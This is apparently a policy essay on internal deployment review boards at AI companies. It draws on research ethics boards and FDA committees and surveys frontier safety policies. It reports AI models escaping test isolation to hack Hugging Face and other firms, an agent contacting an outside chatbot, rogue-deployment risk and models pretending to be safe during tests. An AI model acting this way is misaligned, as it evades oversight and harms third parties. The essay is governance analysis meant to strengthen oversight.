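# Designing internal deployment review boards for AI companies: evidence from research ethics boards and drug advisory committees

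## What a deployment review board decides, and the two kinds of panel it can learn from

A deployment review board is a standing group inside an AI company that judges whether a model may be deployed and on what conditions. It reviews a file, the written evidence and argument for one deployment, and gives its verdict to a decider, the person or body with the final say, such as the chief executive. Several AI companies now leave part of the decision to such a board, but these boards are new, and outsiders have had little chance to assess their judgment.

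Two older kinds of panel do similar work, and researchers have studied them for decades. Institutional review boards (IRBs) must approve research on human subjects before it starts. Advisory committees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) discuss drugs and medical devices in public and vote on the agency's questions. In both, a small group reads an applicant's evidence, argues about it and settles on an answer while the facts are still uncertain. Their record can guide the design of a board for AI, as long as the designer accounts for how that board's work differs from theirs.

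### Why internal use needs its own decision

Internal deployment means making an AI model available for use inside the company that built it, whether or not the company ever releases it to the public. The model might work as a coding or research agent, which carries out tasks by running programs and using other software. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) distinguish internal deployment from development because an internally deployed system is already doing useful work. According to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on governing internal deployment, the most advanced systems will run inside the companies that develop them before they run anywhere else.

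Companies treat internal use as safer because the users are known employees, so they relax the safeguards. Kwon and Casper describe "helpful-only" versions of models, which comply with any request and which companies often use for their own research. They also list permissions that no customer gets: reading the company's private code, writing experimental code, and starting training runs. An agent needs passwords and keys to do these jobs. Staff may also be able to rewrite the standing instructions that steer the model, or connect it to other AI systems that it can then direct, so one employee could cause harm with it, deliberately or through a careless instruction.

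The work these models do adds to the risk. Kwon and Casper quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, saying that the company's model Claude plays a "very active role in designing the next Claude". A flaw in such a model could affect its successor before anyone outside the company has seen either. Unless the company chooses to disclose something, internal use also brings none of the user reports, independent research and press coverage that follow a public release and often lead companies to fix problems.

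METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran a pilot study of agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. The companies took part voluntarily and could withdraw silently or redact what they had shared, so the finding is much less independent than an inspector's would be.

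A safety review timed to the public release comes too late for these risks. It also examines a different system, because customers get the version with safeguards and narrow permissions. The board has to judge a model together with its permissions and intended use. It could reasonably let staff ask a model questions but refuse to let the same model start training runs unsupervised. The board can err by approving a deployment it should have stopped (a false approval) or by stopping one it should have approved (a false refusal).

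### The institutional review board

The IRB system grew out of scandal, and *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* (Jordan, 2019) identifies the Tuskegee study as the decisive American case. For 40 years, researchers tracked syphilis in a marginalised population without outside evaluation or safeguards for the subjects. The study's exposure led to the Belmont Report, which named respect for persons, beneficence and justice as the principles of ethical review, and then in 1991 to the Common Rule, which turned those principles into procedures for research sponsored by 18 federal agencies and departments. By September 2019 there were 11,913 registered IRBs.

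The Common Rule is title 45, part 46 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2020). Its current version, set out in the *Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), requires a research ethics board to have at least five members of varying backgrounds. At least one must have mainly scientific concerns, at least one must have mainly non-scientific concerns, and at least one must have no affiliation with the institution and no immediate family there. One person may fill both the non-scientific and the unaffiliated seat, so four of five members may be on the institution's payroll. A member with a conflict of interest, meaning a stake in the project that could bias their judgement, may answer the board's questions but may not otherwise take part in the review. The board may invite specialists, but they do not vote.

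Except when low-risk work goes through the fast track, the board can act only at a meeting where a majority of its members are present, including at least one non-scientist. Approval requires a majority of those present, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. On a five-member board, three members make a quorum, and if only three attend, two can approve a study.

An IRB can approve a study, require changes before approving it, or refuse it. If it refuses, it must give written reasons and let the researcher respond. For minor changes and listed kinds of minimal-risk research, the chair or an experienced member can give approval alone, but only the full board can refuse it. After approval, the board re-examines riskier studies at least once a year. Researchers must report any change they propose and wait for approval, unless the change removes an immediate hazard to subjects.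 The board can suspend or end a study that breaks the board's conditions or has been linked to unexpected serious harm.

Section 46.112 may be the most important provision in the Common Rule for a company designing its own board. It allows officials of an institution to reject a study that the IRB has approved, but not to approve one that the IRB has not approved.

### The FDA advisory committee

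An FDA advisory committee has no such power. It gives the agency expert advice from outside the government. According to the FDA, a committee ordinarily has nine standing members, including the chair, who serve terms of one to four years. They are physicians, statisticians, engineers, chemists and other specialists. Most committees also have a consumer representative and an industry representative, and the agency can add temporary members for one meeting, such as a patient with the disease in question.

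The director of the FDA division reviewing a product usually decides whether to consult an advisory committee. The FDA's *Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008) describes the preparation that follows if the answer is yes. About 55 business days before the meeting, the agency tells the sponsor, the company seeking approval, what the committee will discuss. The sponsor and FDA staff each write a briefing paper, and the FDA warns sponsors in the guidance against promotional statements that go further than their data. Members receive both papers in full, and the agency posts a version without trade secrets on its website at least two full business days before the meeting.

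At the meeting, the sponsor and the agency present their cases, members of the public speak at an open hearing, and the committee discusses the evidence. The committee often then votes. The FDA's *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008) recommends that all members vote at the same time and that someone then read each name and vote aloud for the public record. The agency makes the final decision. According to FDA guidance for consumers, it generally follows its committees' advice but is not legally required to.

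### A binding gate and public advice

An institutional review board (IRB) can refuse to approve research, and nobody at the institution can overrule that refusal. But the IRB need not meet in public, and most of its members may work for the institution whose research it reviews. A drug advisory committee is made up of outsiders, and the agency it advises can overrule it. By then, however, the public has been able to read the briefing papers, hear the argument and see how each member voted.

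The two kinds of panel also differ in who decides whether a review happens. Research under the Common Rule goes to an IRB unless it falls in an exempt category. An advisory committee meets only when the FDA calls it, and the FDA can call fewer meetings. The newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills counted 38 committee meetings in 2024 and only 11 from January to 6 November 2025. The committees still exist, and in September 2026 the FDA (2026) announced a nationwide search for new members. But a decision-maker who doesn't have to consult an adviser can easily avoid the adviser's review without going against a vote.

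A panel with outside members and public meetings can still be lenient. In July 2026 an FDA panel narrowly recommended wider use of four peptides, which are short chains of amino acids, despite a lack of substantive evidence of their benefits and safety, according to *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* (Fidler, 2026). Fidler called the vote a victory for the health secretary's political agenda.

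An advisory board that is made up of a company's own staff and meets in private combines the weaknesses of both models. It is close to the applicant, as an IRB is, but it has no veto. Its power is only advisory, like a drug advisory committee's, and it lacks the committee's public meetings. Such a board might still do good work, but nothing in its structure would make a decider listen to it, and outsiders would not learn of an override (a decision that goes against the board's verdict).

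### How far the comparison carries

In all three settings, a few people with relevant expertise judge a harm that may never happen, mostly on evidence that the applicant has gathered and written up. The applicant wants approval and often has money at stake. A drug sponsor has a product to sell. For AI companies, *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier) points to competitive pressure. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google announced that it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take. Findings about how panel members read files, weigh risks and influence one another therefore have a fair chance of applying to AI review boards, because they are more about how people deliberate than about drugs.

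Eleven weeks' notice is tolerable for a drug that has spent years in trials, but a company with a new model may want its engineers using it within days, and every week of waiting visibly delays their work. The model also keeps changing. Kwon and Casper note that internal systems lack the release dates and fixed versions that customers demand, so the company can continuously retrain them and connect them to new tools. An IRB can insist on seeing each change in advance, but a board that did the same for an internal AI model would have to meet constantly. The board therefore needs some way to tell which changes matter.

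An advisory committee gets its influence mainly from working in public. An AI company will not publish its file on an unreleased model two days before the meeting, sometimes with good reason, since details of a dangerous ability or a weak safeguard could help an attacker. The IRB is a more usable precedent. It can meet in private, but HHS requires minutes that record attendance, vote counts, the reasons for refusals and a summary of any disputed issue, and federal officials may inspect them.

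IRBs are a better source of evidence than FDA advisory committees on how closeness between reviewers and applicants affects review. IRB members routinely review colleagues, as the members of an AI company's board would, while FDA committee members come from outside the agency and judge another organisation's product. Impartiality still looks harder to achieve at an AI company than on an IRB, because an employee on the board may own shares in the company and may be waiting to use the model under review, whereas a professor on an IRB gains little when a stranger in another department starts a trial.

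A board can copy a drug committee's procedure exactly and still have much poorer evidence to apply it to. FDA committees read summaries of clinical trials, which follow written protocols with the statistics laid out. Nobody has an equivalent for an AI agent. Schuett and colleagues list some of the reasons: the risks change quickly, no one has settled how much risk is acceptable, and future systems might only pretend to be safe during tests. METR describes its assessment of internal agents as a process "with no established template".

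The research ethics model fits AI deployment worst on the question of who can be harmed. The Common Rule protects research subjects, who can normally read a consent form and decline, but AI agents can harm people who have never heard of the deployment. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that European regulators were considering action because agents from the two companies had hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and three other firms. The agents were being tested at the time, and nobody at the four firms had agreed to take part. The Common Rule also tells IRBs not to weigh the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", which keeps an ethics board from ruling on public policy. Under the same clause, an AI company's board would not have to ask what happens when a model helps to build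 its successor, though that question is one of the main reasons for having the board.

### Earlier proposals for AI review committees

Jordan noted in 2019 that people who called for review of AI research often proposed "IRBs" without saying how such a board would work. Jordan's own design took its structure mainly from the institutional biosafety committee, which reviews work with recombinant DNA, and added features of IRBs and of the committees that oversee animal research. Riskier projects would get deeper review. The biosafety model is relevant to protecting people outside the research, because a biosafety committee has to consider what might escape from the laboratory as well as the people taking part.

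In 2023, Schuett and colleagues examined how an AI company could design its own ethics board. They identified five design choices: the board's responsibilities, its legal structure, its members, how it decides and whether its decisions bind, and its resources. One role they considered was acting as an IRB for model releases, with a remit wider than protecting human subjects. They expected an extra check to be desirable but were unsure how much it would add where a company already assessed risk thoroughly. They also warned that other teams might take less care if they relied on the board to catch mistakes. *AI Behind Closed Doors* proposes the body closest to the board discussed here. That body would have the final say on internal deployments and work from the reports of a separate deployment team.

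None of these arguments about design rests on a trial of a working board, but Schuett and colleagues did collect real failures. Google shut down an outside advisory council one week after announcing it, amid protests over some of the members. Axon, which makes Tasers, had an ethics board that lasted three years. Nine of its eleven members resigned after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting the board.

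## How AI companies review internal deployments now

Executives decide on internal deployments at both OpenAI and Anthropic. At OpenAI, they normally hear first from an advisory group of senior staff, and the directors can reverse the executives' decisions. Anthropic informs its directors of decisions but needs their approval only when the safety argument takes a particular form. Neither company has given a review board the power to issue a binding refusal, as an IRB can.

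Companies set out their review arrangements in frontier safety policies, which list the dangerous abilities a company will test for and describe what it will do if it finds them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* includes accountability among their shared features, and describes it as "intentions" to set up internal and external oversight. "Intentions" is accurate because each company writes its own policy and can change it.

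### OpenAI

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) is the fullest public account of the company's process. It tracks three kinds of ability (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement), each with two thresholds. A model at the High threshold makes an existing danger significantly worse, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model at the Critical threshold creates a danger with no ready precedent, and OpenAI needs safeguards while still developing it.

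The file has two parts. A Capabilities Report gives the results of automated tests and any observations that affect how to interpret them. A Safeguards Report lists the ways the proposed deployment could lead to severe harm and the safeguard for each. It also covers how well the safeguards work, how much risk remains and where the information is weak. The framework doesn't specify which team writes either report.

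Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, which consists of leaders from across OpenAI. The group can ask for deeper testing before judging whether a model has crossed a threshold. It can then recommend deployment, request more evidence on the safeguards, or find them inadequate and suggest stronger ones or different conditions. Under the framework, its recommendations should be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

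The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and may accept risks that the group advised against. Under Appendix B of the framework, leadership can also decide without the group taking part, because the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". Leadership appoints every member for a one-year term, chooses whom to reappoint and picks the chair, so a member who often objects could be dropped within a year. The chair makes any final decisions the group needs, and the framework describes no vote, so even a majority of members has no stated way to overrule the chair.

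The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board of directors oversees this process. The committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. This is the only check in the process that can bind the chief executive. According to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*, the committee and the board reviewed the safety assessment for the release of o1, an earlier model, and the committee receives regular reports on newer models. Directors can plan their review of a public release around its launch date, but an internal deployment may not have one, so they could easily learn of it only after staff have started using the model.

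OpenAI's framework covers "significant agents deployed only internally" if they substantially advance what AI systems can do, and the advisory group settles doubtful cases. The required safeguards vary by type of danger. At the High threshold for cybersecurity, OpenAI must have safeguards against misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend, before a large-scale internal deployment. At the High threshold for biology, it needs safeguards against misuse only before external deployment. At the High threshold for self-improvement, the guidelines list only security controls, even though a model that speeds up AI research is most likely to do that work inside the company.

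OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a more staged process in November 2026. The Japanese news article *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) summarises it. A model passes through research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review of both the model and its safeguards between stages. During research, the model stays in an isolated environment. Once deployed internally, it can access the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure, which OpenAI calls a major change in risk.

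Before that step, OpenAI tests how the model behaves and how easily its behaviour can be monitored, partly by replaying records of real coding work inside the company. Afterwards, automated systems monitor everything the model does. These commitments on internal use are more specific than those in the 2025 framework, but the advisory group's role is vaguer. It "may" check the decisions made at each stage, and the board committee oversees them. An optional review is a weak safeguard if the people who want the model also decide whether to request one.

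According to 日本時事新聞, any OpenAI employee can propose that the company publish an incident, and the advisory group decides when people disagree. The group cannot stop a deployment, but it seems to have the final say in these disputes, so it can help determine what outsiders learn afterwards. OpenAI released six reports of unexpected or worrying behaviour in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, from September 2026.

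### Anthropic

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from July 2026, gives the decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying out the policy. They inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares in the company and can choose some of its directors. Anthropic's formal approval process has no equivalent of OpenAI's advisory group.

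The exception is when Anthropic argues that deploying a risky model adds little danger because rivals already have models that are just as risky. The board and the trust must then both approve. A veto is sensible here because a company under commercial pressure can always make this argument, and it could excuse almost any deployment if every developer used it. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company use the same argument only if it publicly acknowledges that it is adjusting its safeguards, keeps them stronger than the competitor's, and judges that the change does not meaningfully raise overall risk. The framework requires no additional approval from directors.

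At Anthropic, the written evidence is a Risk Report. Anthropic (2026) introduced these reports in February, in version 3.0 of the policy, to quantify the risk from all its deployed models. In April it gave the trust the power to request an outside review of a report and to approve the company's chosen reviewers, and promised the trust regular briefings. These powers are useful to a body that otherwise depends on what executives choose to tell it, but they fall well short of the power to stop a deployment.

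Anthropic has also acknowledged that the underlying judgements are uncertain. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research. If the model had crossed it, the company would have had to make a full case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing the wrong goals. Anthropic said that ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like", so it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. Subjective judgements like this one benefit most from review by a second group of people who were not involved in making them.

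The policy's change log also briefly describes the company's own lapses. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had run one round of evaluations three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. This was the company's assessment of its own conduct, though an outside auditor might have agreed. A separate policy, which Anthropic expanded in February 2026, lets staff report suspected breaches and bars retaliation.

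Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. One of them, in February, "dialed back" an earlier commitment to pause development if the company discovered certain capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). In April the company clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. The trust or an employee has much less to hold the company to when pausing is optional than when the company has promised to do it.

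Rapid revision can be useful, since it gave the trust its power over outside reviews. But IRB members know that a university president cannot rewrite the Common Rule. At OpenAI, the advisory group reviews proposed changes to the framework and leadership decides on them, so executives can change the rules that constrain them.

### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI and Meta

The published policies of the other large developers also place the decision with management. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework required a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, before the external launch of a model that had reached a dangerous level of ability. A corporate governance function had to find the case adequate. The framework also required these reviews for large-scale internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research. OpenAI's 2025 guidelines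 list only security controls for that use at the High threshold.

Under Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework of February 2025, executive officers or their delegates make the final decision after receiving test results and a recommendation. In its August 2025 framework, xAI planned to designate "risk owners" responsible for reducing particular risks. A single owner may act faster than a committee but has no fellow members to raise objections. Companies often revise such policies.

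In August 2026 Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had hacked a third party's system. An independent testing company had misconfigured its setup and left the model with internet access, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), posted by Rep. Lieu's office. A review board that asks only how Meta's own staff will use a model would not have caught this risk.

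### What the law requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, addresses internal use more directly than any other current law. Since January 2026, it has required large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Developers must explain in the framework how they review their risk assessments and safeguards when they decide to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". They must also describe their internal governance and how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

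New York's RAISE Act was signed in December 2025 and is due to take effect in January 2027. As amended, it largely follows the California model but sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting safety incidents. Neither state requires a company to set up a separate review board or to give one a veto. A company can comply by publishing a process in which the chief executive decides everything, as long as it follows that process.

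The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out responsibilities in more detail. Companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that follow it assign responsibility for overseeing systemic risk, owning and managing it, supporting and monitoring that work, and providing assurance that the process is sound. This is meant to separate the people who manage a risk from the people who check on them. The code's scope is a weakness, because the AI Act's duties generally attach to models placed on the European market and may not cover a model that a company uses only internally.

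In May 2026, OpenAI responded to the Californian and European rules with a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with the California law and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for the European code. The Irish company's board of directors oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. For details of who approves a deployment, the document refers readers to Appendix B of the *Preparedness Framework*.

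OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers models released outside the company. It covers internal deployment only "in some cases", and then only for the risk that a model gets around oversight. This looks narrower than SB 53, which names the circumvention of oversight as one example of a risk from internal use. An employee using an internal model to plan a cyberattack would be another such risk. SB 53 also sets a lower threshold for severe harm. It counts a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, whereas the *Preparedness Framework* starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

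Having two documents also affects what outsiders can enforce. OpenAI has designated the governance framework as the document California law requires it to publish, but it still calls the *Preparedness Framework* the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. A regulator may find it harder to hold OpenAI to those additional practices, which include most of its promises about internal agents.

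### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking ability got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of the company's research infrastructure and into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full ability, and nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. A research model that OpenAI did not plan to release was mainly responsible, 日本時事新聞 reports. OpenAI began treating the matter as a security incident on 5 July, and later called it a "warning shot".

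No monitor was watching the model. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated the model's capabilities. This is a problem for a review board because it reads a file that the company has prepared, and if the company has misjudged the model, the file will probably contain the same mistake. A board could have caught this mistake only by asking what would happen if the company's estimate were wrong, or by getting an estimate from someone else.

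Timing was also a problem, because OpenAI's framework centres on deployments and OpenAI was still testing the model. The framework allows the company to review a model during development only if its forecasts suggest a severe risk, and in this case the forecast failed. The damage came from an evaluation, which companies use to check whether a model is safe, but OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and large training runs because it thought these were the most dangerous activities.

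The incident is better evidence that companies review models too late than that the advisory group failed. OpenAI has not disclosed whether the group saw the plan for these tests, and under the written rules it may have had no reason to. A board that reviews a model only when staff are about to start using it will miss dangers that arise earlier.

### The August 2026 pause

OpenAI's written rules were tested more directly a month later with Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent. It also told the White House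 about the delay to Astra's release, which an official described as voluntary in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while it gathered more evidence from smaller ones. The new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called this the first time OpenAI had paused aspects of AI development over safety concerns, although it had already paused the internal deployment of one long-running model in July.

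These expensive steps suggest that a threshold written down in advance can make a company slow down. But OpenAI stopped only some of its work on Astra, while the framework required it to "halt further development" of a model with Critical cyber ability until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

OpenAI's governance framework describes treating a model as over a threshold when the company cannot rule that out. OpenAI could not rule out Critical ability in early August, so by that practice the rule on halting already applied on 7 August, even though the company did not confirm that the model had crossed the threshold until *Path to Astra* in September. OpenAI may have regarded its new controls as meeting the standard. That was for an independent reviewer to judge, and none of the announcements reports anyone's judgement.

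The August announcements also do not say who decided on the pause. The Safety Advisory Group may have recommended it, the chief executive may have ordered it without consulting the group, as Appendix B allows, or the directors may have insisted on it. Each possibility has different implications for board design, and outsiders cannot tell which is true. The pause is evidence that OpenAI will sometimes stop, but not that its review body can make it do so.

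In its 2025 framework, OpenAI expected to update the rules again before any model reached the Critical level, but it did not announce a rewrite until Astra had come close to that level. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), most of the document dated back to 2023. In September OpenAI added early guidelines for safety cases in training, and in November it named four outside organisations as embedded assessors. It had reportedly disbanded its Preparedness team during the year. The framework does not specify who prepares the file, so outsiders cannot tell from it who took over that work.

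Anthropic did not pause as OpenAI did. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports Anthropic's position that its safeguards prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause. That may be right, but it is Anthropic's own assessment, and the executives who hold it also decide on deployments.

OpenAI's newer controls were tested on 20 September, when an agent in training found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work, according to 日本時事新聞. Under a rule the company had set in August for its most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. If the rule covered this alert, they missed the deadline by a wide margin. OpenAI then suspended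 training and evaluation of its most capable model until 1 October. It has since built a system that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, but a person must still give the order.

### The arrangements compared

The Google DeepMind row describes its September 2025 framework.

| Body | Members | Advisory or binding | Covers internal use | Published record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
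| OpenAI Safety Advisory Group | Company leaders appointed by the chief executive or a delegate | Advisory | Yes, for significant new agents | Test results and reasons for major deployments |
| OpenAI leadership | Chief executive or a delegate | Binding unless the board reverses it | Yes, as above | Same as above |
| OpenAI board and its Safety and Security Committee | Directors | Committee reviews; board can reverse | Yes, as above | No routine publication promised |
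| Anthropic chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Two executives | Binding | Risk Reports on deployed models | Risk Reports |
| Anthropic board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | Directors; trustees | Informed; both must approve a case that relies on competitors' risk | As above | Changes to their powers |
| Google DeepMind governance function | Not specified | Binding | Large-scale use of models that could greatly speed up AI research | Safety reports on released models |

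The public record consists mostly of approvals. OpenAI promises to document the advisory group's decisions and reasoning, and lets employees request a summary, but it publishes results only for major deployments and may redact them. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic discloses whether or how individual reviewers voted, who dissented, how many internal deployments reviewers refused, or how often executives overrode their advice. Without this information, outsiders cannot tell whether a board that approves everything does so because the submissions are good or because it is unable to refuse.

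## Deciding what the board must review and what it is given

The best-known disputes over an AI deployment board were about whether cases had to go to it. Microsoft and OpenAI shared a Deployment Safety Board, which was meant to review new models for major risks before release. In 2022 Microsoft tested a new version of its search engine, Bing, in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said that Microsoft had not first obtained the board's approval, as Kevin Roose reported in the New York Times's *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance* (2024). Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used any OpenAI model, then confirmed that they had used an early version of GPT-4 and that the board had approved the tests only afterwards.

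Keach Hagey described two more disputes in the Wall Street Journal's *The Secrets and Misdirection Behind Sam Altman's Firing From OpenAI* (2025). In the winter of 2022, Altman, the chief executive, told OpenAI's directors that the joint board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director, asked for proof and found that the joint board had approved only one. Altman later told Mira Murati, another executive, that the legal department had said GPT-4 Turbo, a faster, cheaper version, did not need the joint board's review. When Murati checked, the company's top lawyer denied having said so. The GPT-4 Turbo story comes from a dossier that OpenAI's chief scientist compiled for the directors before they removed Altman in November 2023, so it is one side's evidence.

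Clear rules could have prevented much of this argument. They would have to state whether a small public test counts as a deployment, when a new version of an approved model needs another review, and who decides in doubtful cases. The directors also needed a register of approvals that they could check themselves.

### Events that should trigger a review

The first internal use of a new model is the obvious trigger for board review, but what an agent can do also depends on what it can access. Staff might start with a model that only answers questions, then give it the company's source code, a password and permission to work overnight, all without deploying a new model. Wider access, new tools or permissions, longer unsupervised runs and further training therefore need to trigger review too. So do tests with reduced safeguards, since one such test led to the break-in at Hugging Face.

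The companies' own triggers depend mostly on how dangerous they believe a model to be. OpenAI uses its High and Critical thresholds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company's Risk Reports to cover an internal model if the company determines that the model could pose significantly greater risks, from misaligned behaviour or automated research, than the models in an earlier report. At a minimum, this includes any model the company is deploying for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

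Triggers like these are partly circular, because the company has to judge the danger before anyone decides whether its judgement needs a review. OpenAI's mistaken estimate in July 2026 would have prevented such a trigger from working. Checking whether an agent has received a new password is much easier than judging danger. Anthropic's comparison with earlier models also lets each report raise the baseline for the next one, so a series of modest increases might never count as significant.

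Boards in other industries vary widely in what they review. Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024), in *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, interviewed 17 people who worked with AI or data science, eight of whom reported having an algorithm review board. Four of the eight boards reviewed every algorithm, and a fifth chose its cases by risk. Two read only documentation. The last reviewed whatever developers asked it to, so developers had complete control over its scope. The interviews don't show which arrangement works best, because they are a few people's descriptions of their own organisations and most of the boards had little or no measure of success.

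### The three tiers of ethics review

To avoid meeting over every change to a model, an AI company's board could borrow from IRBs, which sort studies into three tiers.

Exempt research falls into listed categories, such as many surveys and classroom studies, and generally carries no more than minimal risk. The Common Rule defines minimal risk by comparison with the risks of daily life and routine examinations. Exempt studies are still human subjects research. Brigham Young University's *Exempt Review* says investigators must submit the study and wait for the IRB to confirm the exemption before they begin.

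In the expedited tier, one reviewer can approve a study. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a study on the list of eligible research does not qualify for this tier if the reviewer finds that it involves more than minimal risk. The IRB must also have a way of telling all its members which studies it has approved this way, according to HHS's *Use of Expedited Review Procedures* (2003). Members need to know because a single reviewer can make a false approval without anyone else being involved. Everything else goes to the full board.

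An AI company could adapt the tiers as follows. The dividing lines are illustrative, and nobody has tested them.

| Event | Record only | One reviewer | Full board |
|---|---|---|---|
| First internal use | Never | Never | Always |
| Wider access | More staff doing the approved work, up to an approved number | Another team doing similar work | Contractors or other outsiders |
| New tools or permissions | Never | Read-only access to more data of an approved kind | Write access, passwords, internet access, or control of other agents or training runs |
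| Longer unsupervised runs | Never | Up to the longest run tested | Beyond the longest run tested |
| Further training | Never | Repeat tests match the approved model's results | Tests find new abilities or weaker safeguards |
| Tests with safeguards reduced | Never | Isolated system with live monitoring | Any possible route to the internet or shared systems |

The last row needs particular care, because OpenAI also believed it had isolated the models that reached Hugging Face. A reviewer should ask who has tried to break the isolation, and send the case to the full board if nobody has.

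AI has no equivalent of the risks of daily life to use as a baseline, so a company will be tempted to compare each change with the last version it approved. Twenty small changes can then turn a cautious deployment into a dangerous one without the full board reviewing any of them. To catch this, the board could review the accumulated changes every three months, or after a fixed number of approvals by single reviewers.

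### Who assigns the tier

An applicant who wants to start work benefits from being assigned to a low review tier. Federal regulations do not specify who may declare a study exempt, but HHS's *Exempt Research Determination* advises institutions not to let investigators decide alone, because of the potential conflict of interest. HHS does allow an institution to write a checklist of simple yes-or-no questions and let investigators file it and start at once if their answers clearly lead to an exemption. The University of Oregon is more cautious and has an office verify investigators' assessments of their own studies, according to its *Exempt Review Changes*.

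A pilot at ten American universities tested how well self-classification works. Investigators put 542 cases through an online questionnaire based on the federal rules, and each university's IRB classified the same cases independently. The Association for Psychological Science's *Using an Automated Wizard to Process Minimal-Risk Research* reports that the questionnaire usually took less than 15 minutes, gave a full answer in 264 cases, and agreed with the IRB in 81% of those.

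The article suggests that agreement might have been as high as 94% without two sources of disagreement. In at least 10 cases the university applied stricter rules than the regulations required, and in up to 23 the investigator had misunderstood the exempt categories. But misunderstanding by applicants is one of the main dangers of self-classification, so those cases should still count as disagreements. Adjusting only for the universities' stricter rules gives agreement of about 85%.

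Even that figure covers only the easier half of the cases. The questionnaire flagged roughly 30% of all cases for concerns such as research on children or prisoners, and another 120 because investigators seemed to struggle with the definitions of "research" and "human subjects". Investigators also had less to gain from a convenient answer than an engineer with a deadline would, because the IRB was going to classify every case anyway. The IRB's classification is itself an imperfect standard, since IRBs often classify the same study differently.

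The pilot supports using a form to collect facts and flag difficult cases, but it doesn't support leaving the decision to the applicant. In an AI company, the team could report the model version, users, permissions, maximum run length and any training since the last approval. Someone who answers to the board's chair would assign the tier. Any board member could raise a case's tier, but no executive could lower it. The board would also check a random sample of the changes that teams had only recorded.

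A company has an advantage over a university here because its own computer systems control what a model can reach. It could set them to withhold a new password or a longer time limit until someone enters a valid approval number. A team could then no longer skip review by forgetting to apply, though it could still describe its plans misleadingly.

### One account or two

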